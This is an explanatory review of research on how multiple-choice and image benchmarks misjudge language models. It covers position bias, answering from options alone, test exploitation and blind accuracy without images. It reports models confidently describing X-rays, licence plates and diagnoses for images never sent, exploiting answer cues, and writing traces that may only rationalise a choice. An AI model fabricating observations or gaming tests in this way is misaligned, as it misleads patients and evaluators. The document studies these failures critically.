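Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in its input. They gave models 20 documents followed by a question that only one of them answered, and placed that document first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. Most models did best when that document was near the beginning or the end. When given answer options, they generally did best when the correct option came first.

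These effects have different causes and consequences. A model that overlooks the tenth document lacks information it needs, whereas a model that favours the first option has processed all four, but their order still affects its choice. Shuffling a question's options would not help a model that overlooks documents.

The two DeepSeek models performed more consistently across document positions in thinking mode. To find out why, Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking than without. In 38.4% of these cases, the version without thinking had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 27.7% it had failed to pick out the most relevant one. They could not identify a reason in the remaining 33.9%. Longer reasoning thus seems to help by making the model compare its sources. This is weak evidence about whether it also reduces a preference among short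 options, which the model can easily take in at once.

### Choices without a correct answer

Exam questions have correct answers that a model can reach by reasoning. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied choices in which neither option is correct. In one example, a model must choose between a portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The second has a higher expected return but more risk, so the right choice depends on how much risk the investor will accept.

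In the main experiments, the models answered immediately with a single letter. Moving an option could change how strongly a model favoured it, but this changed the choice only when the model was nearly indifferent. An additional test compared four models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with and without written reasoning. Reasoning increased position bias in three models and reversed its direction in the fourth.

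Four small models are too few to support a general rule, but the result shows that written reasoning does not reduce position bias in every task. One possible explanation is that a model can justify either portfolio in its reasoning, so it finds no firm reason to switch from the one it already favours. On an exam question, however, checking the work may show that the favoured option is wrong.

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found a similar contrast when reasoning models judged answers written by others. The models consistently favoured the last answer, but changing the order affected their judgements much less on factual questions than when they had to predict which answer people would prefer. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, favoured the last answer to much the same degree, so reasoning is unlikely to be the only cause of this preference.

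### Longer traces within one model

Xiao Wang (2026) examines in *More Thinking, More Bias* whether a model shows more position bias on the questions it reasons about longest. The study's position bias score measures how much a model's choices depend on the options' position rather than their content.

Wang compared this score with trace length in 13 experimental configurations. Longer traces tended to show more position bias in 12 of them, with correlations from 0.11 to 0.41 after controlling for accuracy. Length therefore explains between about 1% and 17% of the variation in the score that accuracy doesn't explain in those 12 configurations.

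The control is there because hard questions may lead a model both to write more and to guess more, and position preference influences guesses most. Length and bias would then rise together even if neither affected the other. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports a similar pattern on tests of social stereotypes, where wrong answers followed longer traces on average. The correlations between length and correctness were weak, from −0.15 to −0.23.

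The usual way to control for accuracy is a partial correlation:

partial r = (r(length, bias) − r(length, accuracy) × r(bias, accuracy)) ÷ √((1 − r(length, accuracy)²) × (1 − r(bias, accuracy)²))

This removes the part of the link between length and bias that accuracy explains. But accuracy is only a rough measure of difficulty, since a model can guess a hard question correctly or get an easy one wrong. Any difficulty that accuracy doesn't capture still affects the result.

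If difficulty has a correlation of 0.6 with both length and bias, and nothing else connects them, length and bias will have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. If accuracy also has a correlation of −0.7 with difficulty, its correlation with both length and bias is −0.42. The partial correlation between length and bias, controlling for accuracy, is then (0.36 − 0.176) ÷ (1 − 0.176), or about 0.22, even though length has no effect on bias. Difficulty alone could therefore easily produce the lower part of Wang's range. To produce 0.41, it would need a correlation of about 0.76 with both length and bias, which is less plausible but possible.

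### What truncation adds

To test for a causal effect, Wang cut reasoning traces off at different points and recorded how often the model then switched to an option in a position it preferred. For one model, this rate rose from 16% with early cuts to 32% with late cuts.

A truncation experiment can cut the same reasoning traces early and late, which keeps the difficulty of each question constant. If switching rises between the early and late cuts, the rise must come from something that happens during the reasoning. That would be much better evidence that the reasoning process contributes to the bias than the correlation is.

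Cutting reasoning traces at fixed lengths does not settle whether longer reasoning weakens position preference. Only long traces can supply the late cuts, and hard questions produce more of the long traces. The late cuts would therefore come from harder questions on average, and question difficulty could explain any difference between early and late cuts. Cutting every trace at the same fractions of its length, such as a quarter and three quarters, avoids this problem.

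More switching may also reflect less stable answers in general. *Does Thinking More Always Help?* reports that prompting models to continue thinking first raises their accuracy and then lowers it, and attributes the pattern to greater variation in their output. A model that switches answers twice as often will move to its preferred position more often even if it picks each new answer at random. For example, if it switches on 48% of early cuts and 96% of late ones, and picks at random among the three other options, the rate of switching to any one of them rises from 16% to 32%. Switching would therefore show that longer reasoning strengthens position preference only if a growing share of switches went to preferred positions.

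### An early guess

Alternatively, bias may come first and make the trace longer. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The First Impression Problem*, found that reasoning models form a preliminary guess as soon as they receive a question, often without writing it down. They elicited this guess by making the model answer directly. When the guess conflicts with the reasoning that follows, the model tends to keep re-examining its work, which makes its traces 21% to 43% longer.

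Two interventions support a causal link between the guess and the redundant reasoning. Removing the question from the model's input partway through reduced that reasoning, and planting a bias in the model also changed how much it reflected. Further experiments suggested that excessive attention to the question is one of the main ways the guess affects later steps. None of the remedies Dang and colleagues tried removed the guess's influence.

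Their finding concerns the length of reasoning rather than the order of options, but it suggests how the two might be connected. Suppose a model's first guess on the X-ray question is B, partly because of its position, while the image supports D. The conflict leads to a long trace, and sometimes the model returns to B. On another question, the guess and the image agree, so the trace is short and the answer stays the same in most option orders. Long traces would then correlate with position bias because an early preference had caused both.

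On this account, a longer trace might still do some harm, since a guess that keeps its influence has more chances to determine the answer. That would fit the truncation result. An experimenter could test this by reading out the guess for each order of the options and checking whether traces are longest when the guess follows position but the reasoning supports a different option.

*Value Leakage* (2026) shows how an early estimate can also produce the opposite correlation. It tested whether models' own values influence their answers to questions about quantities, where an estimate on one side of a threshold counted as "bad". In Claude Opus 4.7, longer reasoning was correlated with less bias on 8 of 9 questions. But models reasoned longer and made more estimates when their first estimate fell on the bad side, so the paper warns against concluding that longer reasoning helps prevent bias. For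 the same reason, a positive correlation between reasoning length and bias doesn't establish that longer reasoning increases bias.

### How both findings can hold

Reasoning can lower a model's position bias overall even if the remaining bias is greatest on the questions with the longest traces. For example, a hypothetical test might have 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. Without reasoning, a model's answer depends on the order of the options in 10% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones, or 16 questions in all. With reasoning, the model writes short traces for the easy questions and long traces for the hard ones, and the rates fall to 2.5% and 20%, or 6 questions in all.

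Reasoning cut the number of order-dependent answers by more than half compared with the version without it. Within the reasoning version, such answers were eight times as common after long traces as after short ones. This does not mean that the model would have done better on the hard questions by thinking less. Testing that requires varying the amount of reasoning on the same questions.

Kraishan made both comparisons for six other biases, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. The study used 30 management scenarios, each in a neutral version and one designed to trigger a bias. Reasoning models were no less biased than matched models without reasoning. Their bias was 0.031 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.074, so the difference could be chance. Bias also did not reliably fall in any model as it used more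 reasoning on the same scenarios.

The experiment also shows why the length of reasoning has to be measured. Kraishan capped reasoning at 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. GPT-5.1 averaged between 116 and 118 reasoning tokens at all three caps, so comparing its results by cap would have meant comparing nearly identical amounts of reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged only 620 tokens at the highest cap, which leaves open the effect of much longer reasoning.

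A similar experiment on option order would give one model the same questions at several measured lengths of reasoning, with the options in every order at each length. It would also need images to settle the matter for multimodal models, since Kraishan, Ku and Li and colleagues all used text. The nearest multimodal comparison, by Tang and colleagues, is between two versions of Qwen3-VL, but it concerns where models put the correct answer when they write questions, not how they choose an answer.

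## Answering from the options alone

Shuffling a question's options leaves their wording unchanged. A partial-input test measures how much that wording reveals about the correct answer by showing the model only the options. In the X-ray example, the model would see the four possible findings but neither the question nor the film.

A model that sees only the answer options can score well above chance for several reasons. Option length may hint at the correct answer, or the model may prefer a letter that happens to suit the answer key. The correct option may be the only true statement. The model may also guess what the question was or remember it from its training data.

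*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) examined several of these explanations with 11,990 questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the question, but it answered A 92% of the time, and A was correct more often than any other letter. To remove the effect of letter preferences, Ovcharov placed the correct option at each of the four positions in turn. A model that ignores what the options say averages 25% across the four placements, so any excess must come from the options' content. Of the eighteen models, GPT-5.6 exceeded 25% by 26.5 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 24.0, GPT-5.4 by 10.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 8.1. The other fourteen were within 3.1 points of chance.

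The options in this exam are complete legal statements. One question is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one of the wrong ones is "perform various everyday transactions", which is not the law's wording. Someone who knows Ukraine's Civil Code could pick the right one without seeing the question. Simpler methods did much worse, with 27.8% for always choosing the longest option and 12.8% for searching Ukrainian legislation for the exact wording. Ovcharov concludes that the models recognise which option sounds like real law. On LEXam, a set of law exams with options such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question, the score on the same test was no better than chance.

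### Measuring what the options add

A model that can answer from the options alone might still work from the question when it has one. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much the options help when the question is present. They ran 27 language models on 15 text benchmarks and varied what each model saw before it reasoned:

- only the options;
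- the question and the options together;
- only the question, which the model then answered in its own words;
- only the question at first, with the options following once the model had reasoned.

Simply comparing accuracy with and without options would be misleading, because a list of options lets the model guess. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that options raised accuracy on news questions by an average of 11.0 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21.3 for GPT-4o mini. But a weaker model has more questions to guess at, so these gaps do not show which model gains more from the wording of the options.

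Raman and colleagues correct for guessing with a measure they call exploitation:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

A_MC is the model's accuracy when it has the question and the options, A_FT is its accuracy in free text, and k is the number of options. A model that could answer a share A_FT of the questions without the options, and picked at random on the rest, would score A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k on the multiple-choice version. E is A_MC minus that score.

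Suppose a model scores 0.80 with four options and 0.60 without them. The first bracket is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55, the second term is 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45, and E is 0.10. Random guessing accounts for half of the 20-point gap, and the other half comes from some other effect of the options.

E measures how much the list of options helped, whatever the reason. Raman and colleagues go too far when they read a positive E as accuracy that depends on the options rather than on underlying knowledge. A model that could rule out two wrong options on every question it couldn't answer, and then guessed between the remaining two, would also score 0.80 (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50). Ruling out those options might take real knowledge of the subject.

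The highest possible E also depends on the model. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.34% in free text, so even a perfect score with four options would give it an E of only 0.17. A model with a lower free-text score can reach a much higher E, so ranking models by E partly ranks them by how much room they had to improve.

### Reasoning with the options in view

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they answered in free text. Raman and colleagues report even larger gaps for reasoning models, but o3 must be an exception, because its free-text score was already within 23 points of the maximum. Reasoning models generally had the highest E. Among them, size did not predict E, and the three with the highest E each had fewer than 14 billion parameters. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options, so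 the larger ones differed from the smaller ones mainly in scoring higher without them.

When a model calculates a wrong value that isn't among the options, it can still answer correctly by picking the nearest one. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes replies that do this, including some that state that the calculated value is not among the options. Raman and colleagues found this pattern in only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. Most of the benefit of having options must have come from something else, such as elimination or working backwards from each option.

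When the models saw only the options, every reasoning model did better than every non-reasoning model. The best, Qwen3-32B, scored 13 points above chance.

A model can get less help from the options if it reasons before seeing them. For non-reasoning models, Raman and colleagues could require a single letter at the second step, which left no room to compare the options in writing. The researchers conclude that multiple choice is a good guide to free-text performance under this condition. Reasoning models, however, start reasoning again as soon as the options appear, so the two-step format is a weaker safeguard for them unless the experimenter can switch off reasoning for the second step, as Raman and colleagues did with Qwen3.

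Answer options don't always improve accuracy. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on stories that required tracking what each character believes. Removing the options substantially raised the accuracy of reasoning models, because they had tended to look for arguments for each option instead of following the story. When Qwen3-8B answered without reasoning, removing the options lowered its accuracy from 0.557 to 0.510.

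### When the right answer is missing

Elimination works only if the correct answer is one of the options. Raman and colleagues therefore replaced one option in every question with "No other option is correct". On four-option tests, the new option replaced the correct answer in a quarter of the questions and a wrong answer in the rest.

With the question hidden, the change cut the reasoning models' lead over the other models from 12.63 points to 5.29. The lead shrank partly because the reasoning models chose the new option 55.82% of the time, compared with 30.05% for the others, though it was correct only 25% of the time. In their traces, the reasoning models often treated the item as a trick question. The smaller lead is therefore poor evidence that the cues in the other options no longer helped the models.

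When the question was included, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B reasoned about it first and then saw the amended options, which included "No other option is correct". When the correct answer was missing, the model chose this new option 58% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. When the correct answer was there, it wrongly chose the new option only 6% of the time. So the model didn't favor the new option in general, but it often chose a wrong answer when the correct one was missing.

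More recent models still do this. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the correct option, warned models that there might be no valid choice and penalised wrong answers. In its main experiments, models picked an invalid option in 9.9% to 52.2% of cases. On questions that they had consistently answered correctly before that option was removed, the rate was 10.2% for GPT-5 and 19.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.

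### Harder wrong options

Test developers often respond to high scores by adding more wrong options or more plausible ones. MMLU-Pro, for example, raises the number of options in MMLU from four to ten. To compare tests with different numbers of options, Raman and colleagues rescale the options-only accuracy A to (kA − 1)/(k − 1), where k is the number of options per question. The rescaled score is 0 at chance and 1 when every answer is correct.

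On this scale, most models gained less from the options alone on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, but two Mistral models gained more. Reasoning models also gained more on MMLU-Pro than non-reasoning models did on MMLU. MMLU-Pro's options made the questions harder but did not reliably remove the clues.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, found a larger problem when they trained Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option without the question. On items it had not seen, the model scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro. Chance is 25% on MMLU and 10% on MMLU-Pro, so on a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, the results are 0.19 and 0.34. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by models are easier to tell apart from correct ones. On MMMU-Pro,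 a ten-option test about images, the trained model scored 51% with neither the image nor the question.

These figures measure the cues in the tests, not how much models normally rely on them. Before the training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A cue that a model can learn from thousands of labelled examples may have little influence on a model without that training.

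### How models choose without the question

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, studied how models choose correct answers without seeing the question. They tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test. Every model answered with and without the question, and with and without written reasoning.

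All 12 models scored well above chance when given only the answer options, and GPT-5 reached an accuracy of 0.557 on ARC. Reasoning significantly raised options-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. When the models also saw the question, reasoning helped in 25 or 27 of the combinations (the paper gives both numbers). Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer raised its options-only accuracy only slightly.

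This seems to conflict with the experiments by Raman and colleagues, where reasoning models had a clear lead, but reasoning models may be better at using options mainly because they are better models. Raman and colleagues compared different models, which also differ in training and general ability, whereas Balepur and colleagues switched reasoning on and off within each model.

To see which strategies the traces describe, the researchers read 180 options-only traces on ARC from three of the models and sorted what they found into five kinds:

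- recalling a fact that supports an option;
- discarding options that are false;
- noticing a pattern, such as three options being non-renewable resources;
- guessing the hidden question and answering it;
- using a superficial cue, such as choosing 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number.

When a trace guessed the question, the guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time if the answer was correct and 9% of the time if it was wrong. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

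### Defect or skill

Chandak and colleagues regard a model's success without seeing the question as a defect of the multiple-choice format. They argue that the format measures whether a model can tell a correct answer from incorrect ones, which is easier than producing one. Balepur and colleagues reply that such success is not always a flaw. Students with partial knowledge also eliminate options and work out what an examiner probably had in mind, which takes some of the knowledge the exam is meant to test.

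How much the disagreement matters depends on what the score is for. A hospital might want to know how well a model will answer doctors' open questions. Doctors won't supply four options that include the right answer, so the score is too high whether the model gained its extra points by skilful elimination or by picking the longest option. If the hospital wants to sort reports into four fixed categories, elimination is part of the task because the model will have the list of categories in actual use, though it won't have the accidental cues that question writers leave.

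The defence is much weaker for image questions. A model might correctly infer from the four options that the hidden question was "What does this film show?", but the question does not reveal what the film shows. An options-only score above chance on medical image questions is therefore hard to attribute to the skill the test is meant to measure.

Someone who only wants to rank models has less reason to worry if every model gains about equally from the options. The evidence is mixed. Chandak and colleagues found that several models changed rank when they answered in free text. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) removed from 12 benchmarks the items they classified as having shortcuts, and the ranking of ten models did not change. But the remaining items still had options, so this does not show that the ranking would hold if models answered in free text.

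*BenchMarker* also applies the second position as a rule. It counts an item as having a shortcut only if models can solve it from the options alone and the question they infer differs from the real one. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, models could solve 83% of the items from the options, but only 6% counted as having shortcuts under this rule. Nearly all of that difference depends on the assumption that a model that reconstructed the question used it to find the answer.

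### What the traces can support

The rates of 83% and 9% show that correct answers and correct guesses about the question tend to occur together, but not which came first. A model might pick the description of the pneumothorax because it is the longest option, and then write that the question must have been about a chest X-ray with a line at the lung's edge. That guess will often be close to the original question, because the correct answer fits that question. If the model had picked a wrong option, it would have made up a question to suit that one. Matches would then be common after right answers and rare after wrong ones, even if the guess never influenced the choice.

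Balepur and colleagues ran three checks on the traces, and none of them rules this out. In the first, models mostly kept the same answer when they began to write out their reasoning, which would also happen if the reasoning merely justified a choice made in some other way. In the second, GPT-5 correctly identified the model's chosen option from its trace more than 90% of the time, which shows that the trace agrees with the answer but not that it led to it.

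In a third, more demanding check, the researchers altered the options of 42 questions, for example by duplicating the correct one or replacing it with "banana". The models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration. But these changes are conspicuous, and a slight difference in length or style could still affect a choice without appearing in the trace. Models often fail to mention even planted hints that change their answers.

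Other results in the same paper count against relying heavily on the traces. GPT-5 could not tell from the traces whether an answer was right or wrong. Merely attempting to guess the question did not predict success on ARC or MMLU. The text lists superficial cues and unsupported answers as predictors of failure on ARC, but only superficial cues are statistically significant in the paper's regression, and no strategy is significant on MMLU.

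Balepur and colleagues call the traces soft evidence. The traces are useful for deciding which cues to test, and they show that models can produce plausible reconstructions of a hidden question. They don't establish how often a model's success depends on those reconstructions, so the figure of 6% for TruthfulQA may be too low.

### Repairing the questions

Balepur and colleagues found a cue in one trace that they could test directly. The hidden question asked which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, the correct answer, on the grounds that it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle instead. This result supported the explanation in the trace, but it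 comes from only one question. Guidelines for exam writers already advise keeping options similar in content.

Repairing benchmarks on a larger scale often causes new problems. *BenchMarker* estimates that the share of items with a "wrong" option that is actually correct rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro, and that the share with implausible wrong options rose from 7% to 17%. In the same paper, three models tried to fix flawed TruthfulQA questions, and 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions had a new error.

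Deleting the questions that a model can answer from the options alone is no more dependable, because a stronger model may still be able to answer the rest that way. Ovcharov used Claude Haiku 4.5 to filter the Ukrainian exam, which left 8,128 questions. Given only the options, Haiku then scored 20.4% on these, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

### Free text and pooled answers

Removing the options avoids these problems. In what Chandak and colleagues call answer matching, a model receives only the question and replies in its own words. A second model judges whether the reply means the same as the reference answer. This is easier than judging the reply without a reference, because the second model doesn't have to solve the problem.

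One comparison of grading methods used Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On difficult maths problems, multiple-choice results had a π of 0.26 with a rule-based check of free-text answers, mostly because models picked the right option for problems they could not solve without the options. When a small model with 1.7 billion parameters graded the free-text answers by matching them to the reference answer, π was 0.97. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, recent models used as graders agreed with human graders about as closely as the humans agreed with each other. Scores on GPQA Diamond were more than 20% lower when models answered in free text than when they chose from options. Free-text testing with this grading cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when given options.

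The method needs questions with one clear answer. "What does this film show?" would not qualify, since a reply could truthfully mention the ribs, the heart or a chest drain. Removing such questions cut the two tests by more than half and left a larger share of science and maths questions. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether the matcher would wrongly accept a vague reply or one that gave several answers.

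Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, keep the options but make elimination harder. They take several questions about the same passage, image or topic, combine all the options in one list and have the model assign an option to each question. A wrong answer to one question may be the right answer to another, so spotting an option that looks correct helps the model less. They call the resulting drop in accuracy the elimination credit.

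On QuALITY, a test about long passages, the credit was 0.03 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.24 for both Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b. On MMMU-Pro, nine models that take images lost between 0.06 and 0.18, and InternVL3-8B dropped from fourth place to last. The number of options does not explain the losses. When Eltahir and colleagues replaced the wrong options on QuALITY with an equal number of correct answers to unrelated questions, every text model did at least as well as on ordinary multiple choice.

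Eltahir and colleagues found that the weakest models depended most on elimination, whereas Raman and colleagues found the most exploitation among reasoning models. The two measures differ because a pooled list still contains the correct answer, which a capable model can recognise. Eltahir and colleagues also ran their models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so the elimination credit of a model that reasons at length over a pooled list is unknown.

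## Answering without the image

Another partial-input test keeps the question and options but withholds the image. In the X-ray example, the model would read "What does this film show?" and the four findings, but receive no film. Goyal and colleagues had to train a separate question-only model for this comparison in 2016. Current multimodal models also run on text alone, so an experimenter can give one model the same test with and without images and compare the scores. Below, "blind accuracy" means the score without images.

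A well-behaved model would reply that the image is missing. But multiple-choice prompts usually require a letter as the answer, so accuracy without the image doesn't show whether the model detected that it was missing. Open-ended questions are better for testing this.

### Descriptions of images nobody sent

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models 200 open-ended questions about images without sending the images. The questions covered 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates. They call a reply a "mirage" if it describes the missing image without expressing doubt. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

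The replies were often very specific. When asked whether a chest X-ray was abnormal, GPT-5 wrote a structured report describing clear lungs and no visible pneumothorax. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and a count of exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with suitable anatomical detail.

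Small changes to the prompt made mirages more common. A standard instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the mirage rate to 90–100% for most models. The companies' chat applications detected missing images more often than the same models did through their APIs, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the message removed that advantage. A failed upload could therefore go undetected if the surrounding software still reports an attachment.

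The exact rates depend on a broad definition of a mirage. GPT-5 judged the replies and was instructed to check only whether each one mentioned a missing image or showed uncertainty. Any other reply counted as a mirage, even if it described nothing visual. The published examples leave little doubt that the behaviour is common, but a stricter definition might give lower rates.

Asadi and colleagues also examined which diseases a model reports when there is no image. They told Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached and asked it for a final diagnosis, 200 times for each of five kinds of image. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

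This skew comes from one model that was falsely told an image was attached. It may arise because medical images in textbooks and online collections mostly show disease, which would make disease a reasonable guess. Models can also invent normal findings, as GPT-5 did when it reported clear lungs. A patient whose X-ray failed to upload could therefore receive either a false alarm or false reassurance.

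### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues then tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, with and without the images or video frames. Three of the benchmarks covered radiology (VQA-RAD), microscopy (MicroVQA) and general medicine (MedXpertQA-MM). The others were MMMU-Pro, which covers college subjects, and two video benchmarks. The prompts did not change when the images were missing, so most still included an instruction to answer from the image provided.

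On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

The paper also claims that, for every model on every benchmark, the score without images was larger than the gain from adding them. Its own counts for Gemini 3 Pro do not fit this claim. Without images, the model answered 758 of the 2,000 MedXpertQA-MM questions correctly (37.9%), and images raised its score by 39.9 points to 77.8%. On MicroVQA, images raised its score by 36.7 points, from 32.1% to 68.8%. These counts come from a separate part of the study, so different settings might explain the mismatch. Among three models, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy with images and the lowest without them on all three benchmarks with published counts. Models therefore differ widely around the average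 of 70% to 80%.

### Correcting for chance

The share of accuracy that a model keeps without images is also misleading because it includes lucky guesses. The VQA-RAD questions in this study have yes-or-no answers. A model that scores 70% with images could guess at random without them, score 50%, and appear to have kept 71% of its accuracy.

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, correct for this by subtracting the chance level from both scores:

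retention = (blind accuracy − chance) ÷ (image accuracy − chance)

Suppose a model scores 0.40 without images and 0.60 with them on a four-option test. The raw ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 0.67. Subtracting the chance score of 0.25 from both scores gives a corrected retention of 0.15 ÷ 0.35, or 0.43. The model therefore keeps less than half of its above-chance score without the images.

The correction is easy to interpret if a model can answer some questions correctly without guessing and guesses the rest at random. It would need to answer 20% without guessing to score 0.40, since 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40, and about 47% to score 0.60. Dividing 20% by 47% gives the same 0.43.

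Ye and colleagues applied the formula to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. The table gives its results on the multiple-choice questions of five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | With image | Without image | Chance | Raw ratio | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 0.493 | 0.409 | 0.377 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse | 0.465 | 0.394 | 0.260 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MMMU | 0.506 | 0.413 | 0.263 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
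| MMVP | 0.660 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| MMStar | 0.554 | 0.261 | 0.269 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

BLINK, a test of visual perception, and MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams, have similar raw ratios. But BLINK has fewer options per question, so guessing accounts for most of the model's score there. After the correction for guessing, the model keeps 27% of its above-chance accuracy on BLINK and 66% on MathVerse without the image.

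The same correction lowers the figures for frontier models. MedXpertQA-MM questions have five options, so chance accuracy is 0.20. From the counts that Asadi and colleagues published, retention falls from 0.67 to 0.52 for GPT-5.1, from 0.75 to 0.64 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 0.49 to 0.31 for Gemini 3 Pro. Even after the correction, these models get a good deal of their accuracy without images.

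Corrected retention becomes unreliable when a model does little better than chance with the image, because the formula then divides by a very small number. The 95% interval is 0.09 to 0.45 for BLINK and −0.42 to 0.34 for MMVP. Retention also depends on the chance level chosen. On HallusionBench, it is 0.79 if chance is zero, as for free-text answers, and −0.26 if chance is 0.5, as for yes-or-no answers. The formula also assumes that a model without information guesses at random. If the model favours a letter that is correct more often than the others, its blind score will exceed chance even if it ignores the question.

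### Why blind answers are often right

A model can score above chance without seeing the image by using wording cues, general knowledge or memorised test items. A wording cue might be an option much longer than the rest. General knowledge is enough to answer a question such as "How many layers does the earth have?", even if it comes with a diagram. The test question and its answer may also have been in the model's training data.

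Asadi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the questions themselves contain cues. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that can't process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large four-option benchmark about chest X-rays. On the benchmark's private test questions, it beat all the frontier multimodal models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

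The small model probably learned regularities in the benchmark, such as which findings are usually present and how correct options are usually worded. The original Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. General medical knowledge is not a good explanation either, since much larger models have more of it and scored lower.

The comparison with radiologists is better evidence about the test than about radiologists, because they do not study a benchmark's answer patterns before taking it. The result also does not show that frontier models use the same cues. Similarly, the options-only model that Chandak and colleagues trained did not show how much ordinary models rely on the options.

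Another result suggests that memory plays a part. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the MicroVQA dataset. The name contains no information about cells or patients, so it must have helped the model draw on something it had learned about such tests, perhaps particular questions or only the style of their correct answers. The prompts in the main experiment also named the datasets, which may have raised some of the scores without images.

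An experimenter can rule out memorised items by writing new questions that are not in any model's training data. Matched edits test for dependence on wording. General knowledge is harder to rule out because many sensible questions contain information that makes some answers more likely. If the X-ray question mentioned sudden chest pain in a tall young man, a doctor would also think of pneumothorax before seeing the film.

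The three causes have different consequences in a hospital. Knowledge of which diseases are common still applies to a new patient, although it doesn't reveal what that patient's film shows. A wording cue disappears when doctors ask questions in their own words, and a memorised answer is useless for a patient who wasn't in the test.

### Asking the model to guess

Test developers often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the prompt unchanged. GPT-5.1 scored lower on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro when told to guess. The unchanged prompt led to higher scores in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, lower scores in 5 and equal scores in 2.

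Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in two ways. When it answers as if an image were present, it describes one that fits the question, drawing on associations that it does not use when it is explicitly guessing. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the added instruction also asked the model to give a reason for its choice, and permission to guess may have led it to put in less effort. They acknowledge that they have not identified the internal mechanism.

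A developer who asks the model to guess may underestimate how many questions it can answer without images. Removing the image and leaving the prompt unchanged is safer, though the evidence for this comes from only one model.

### Removing the questions that text can answer

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for comparing models on an existing benchmark. Each model first takes the test without images. The experimenter then deletes every question that any model answered correctly, and gives the models the remaining questions with their images. The experimenter can also train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the deleted ones, and remove any other questions it can answer. Asadi and colleagues skipped that step when they applied B-Clean to three benchmarks. The table shows how many questions remained, and each model's accuracy with images before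 and after cleaning, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
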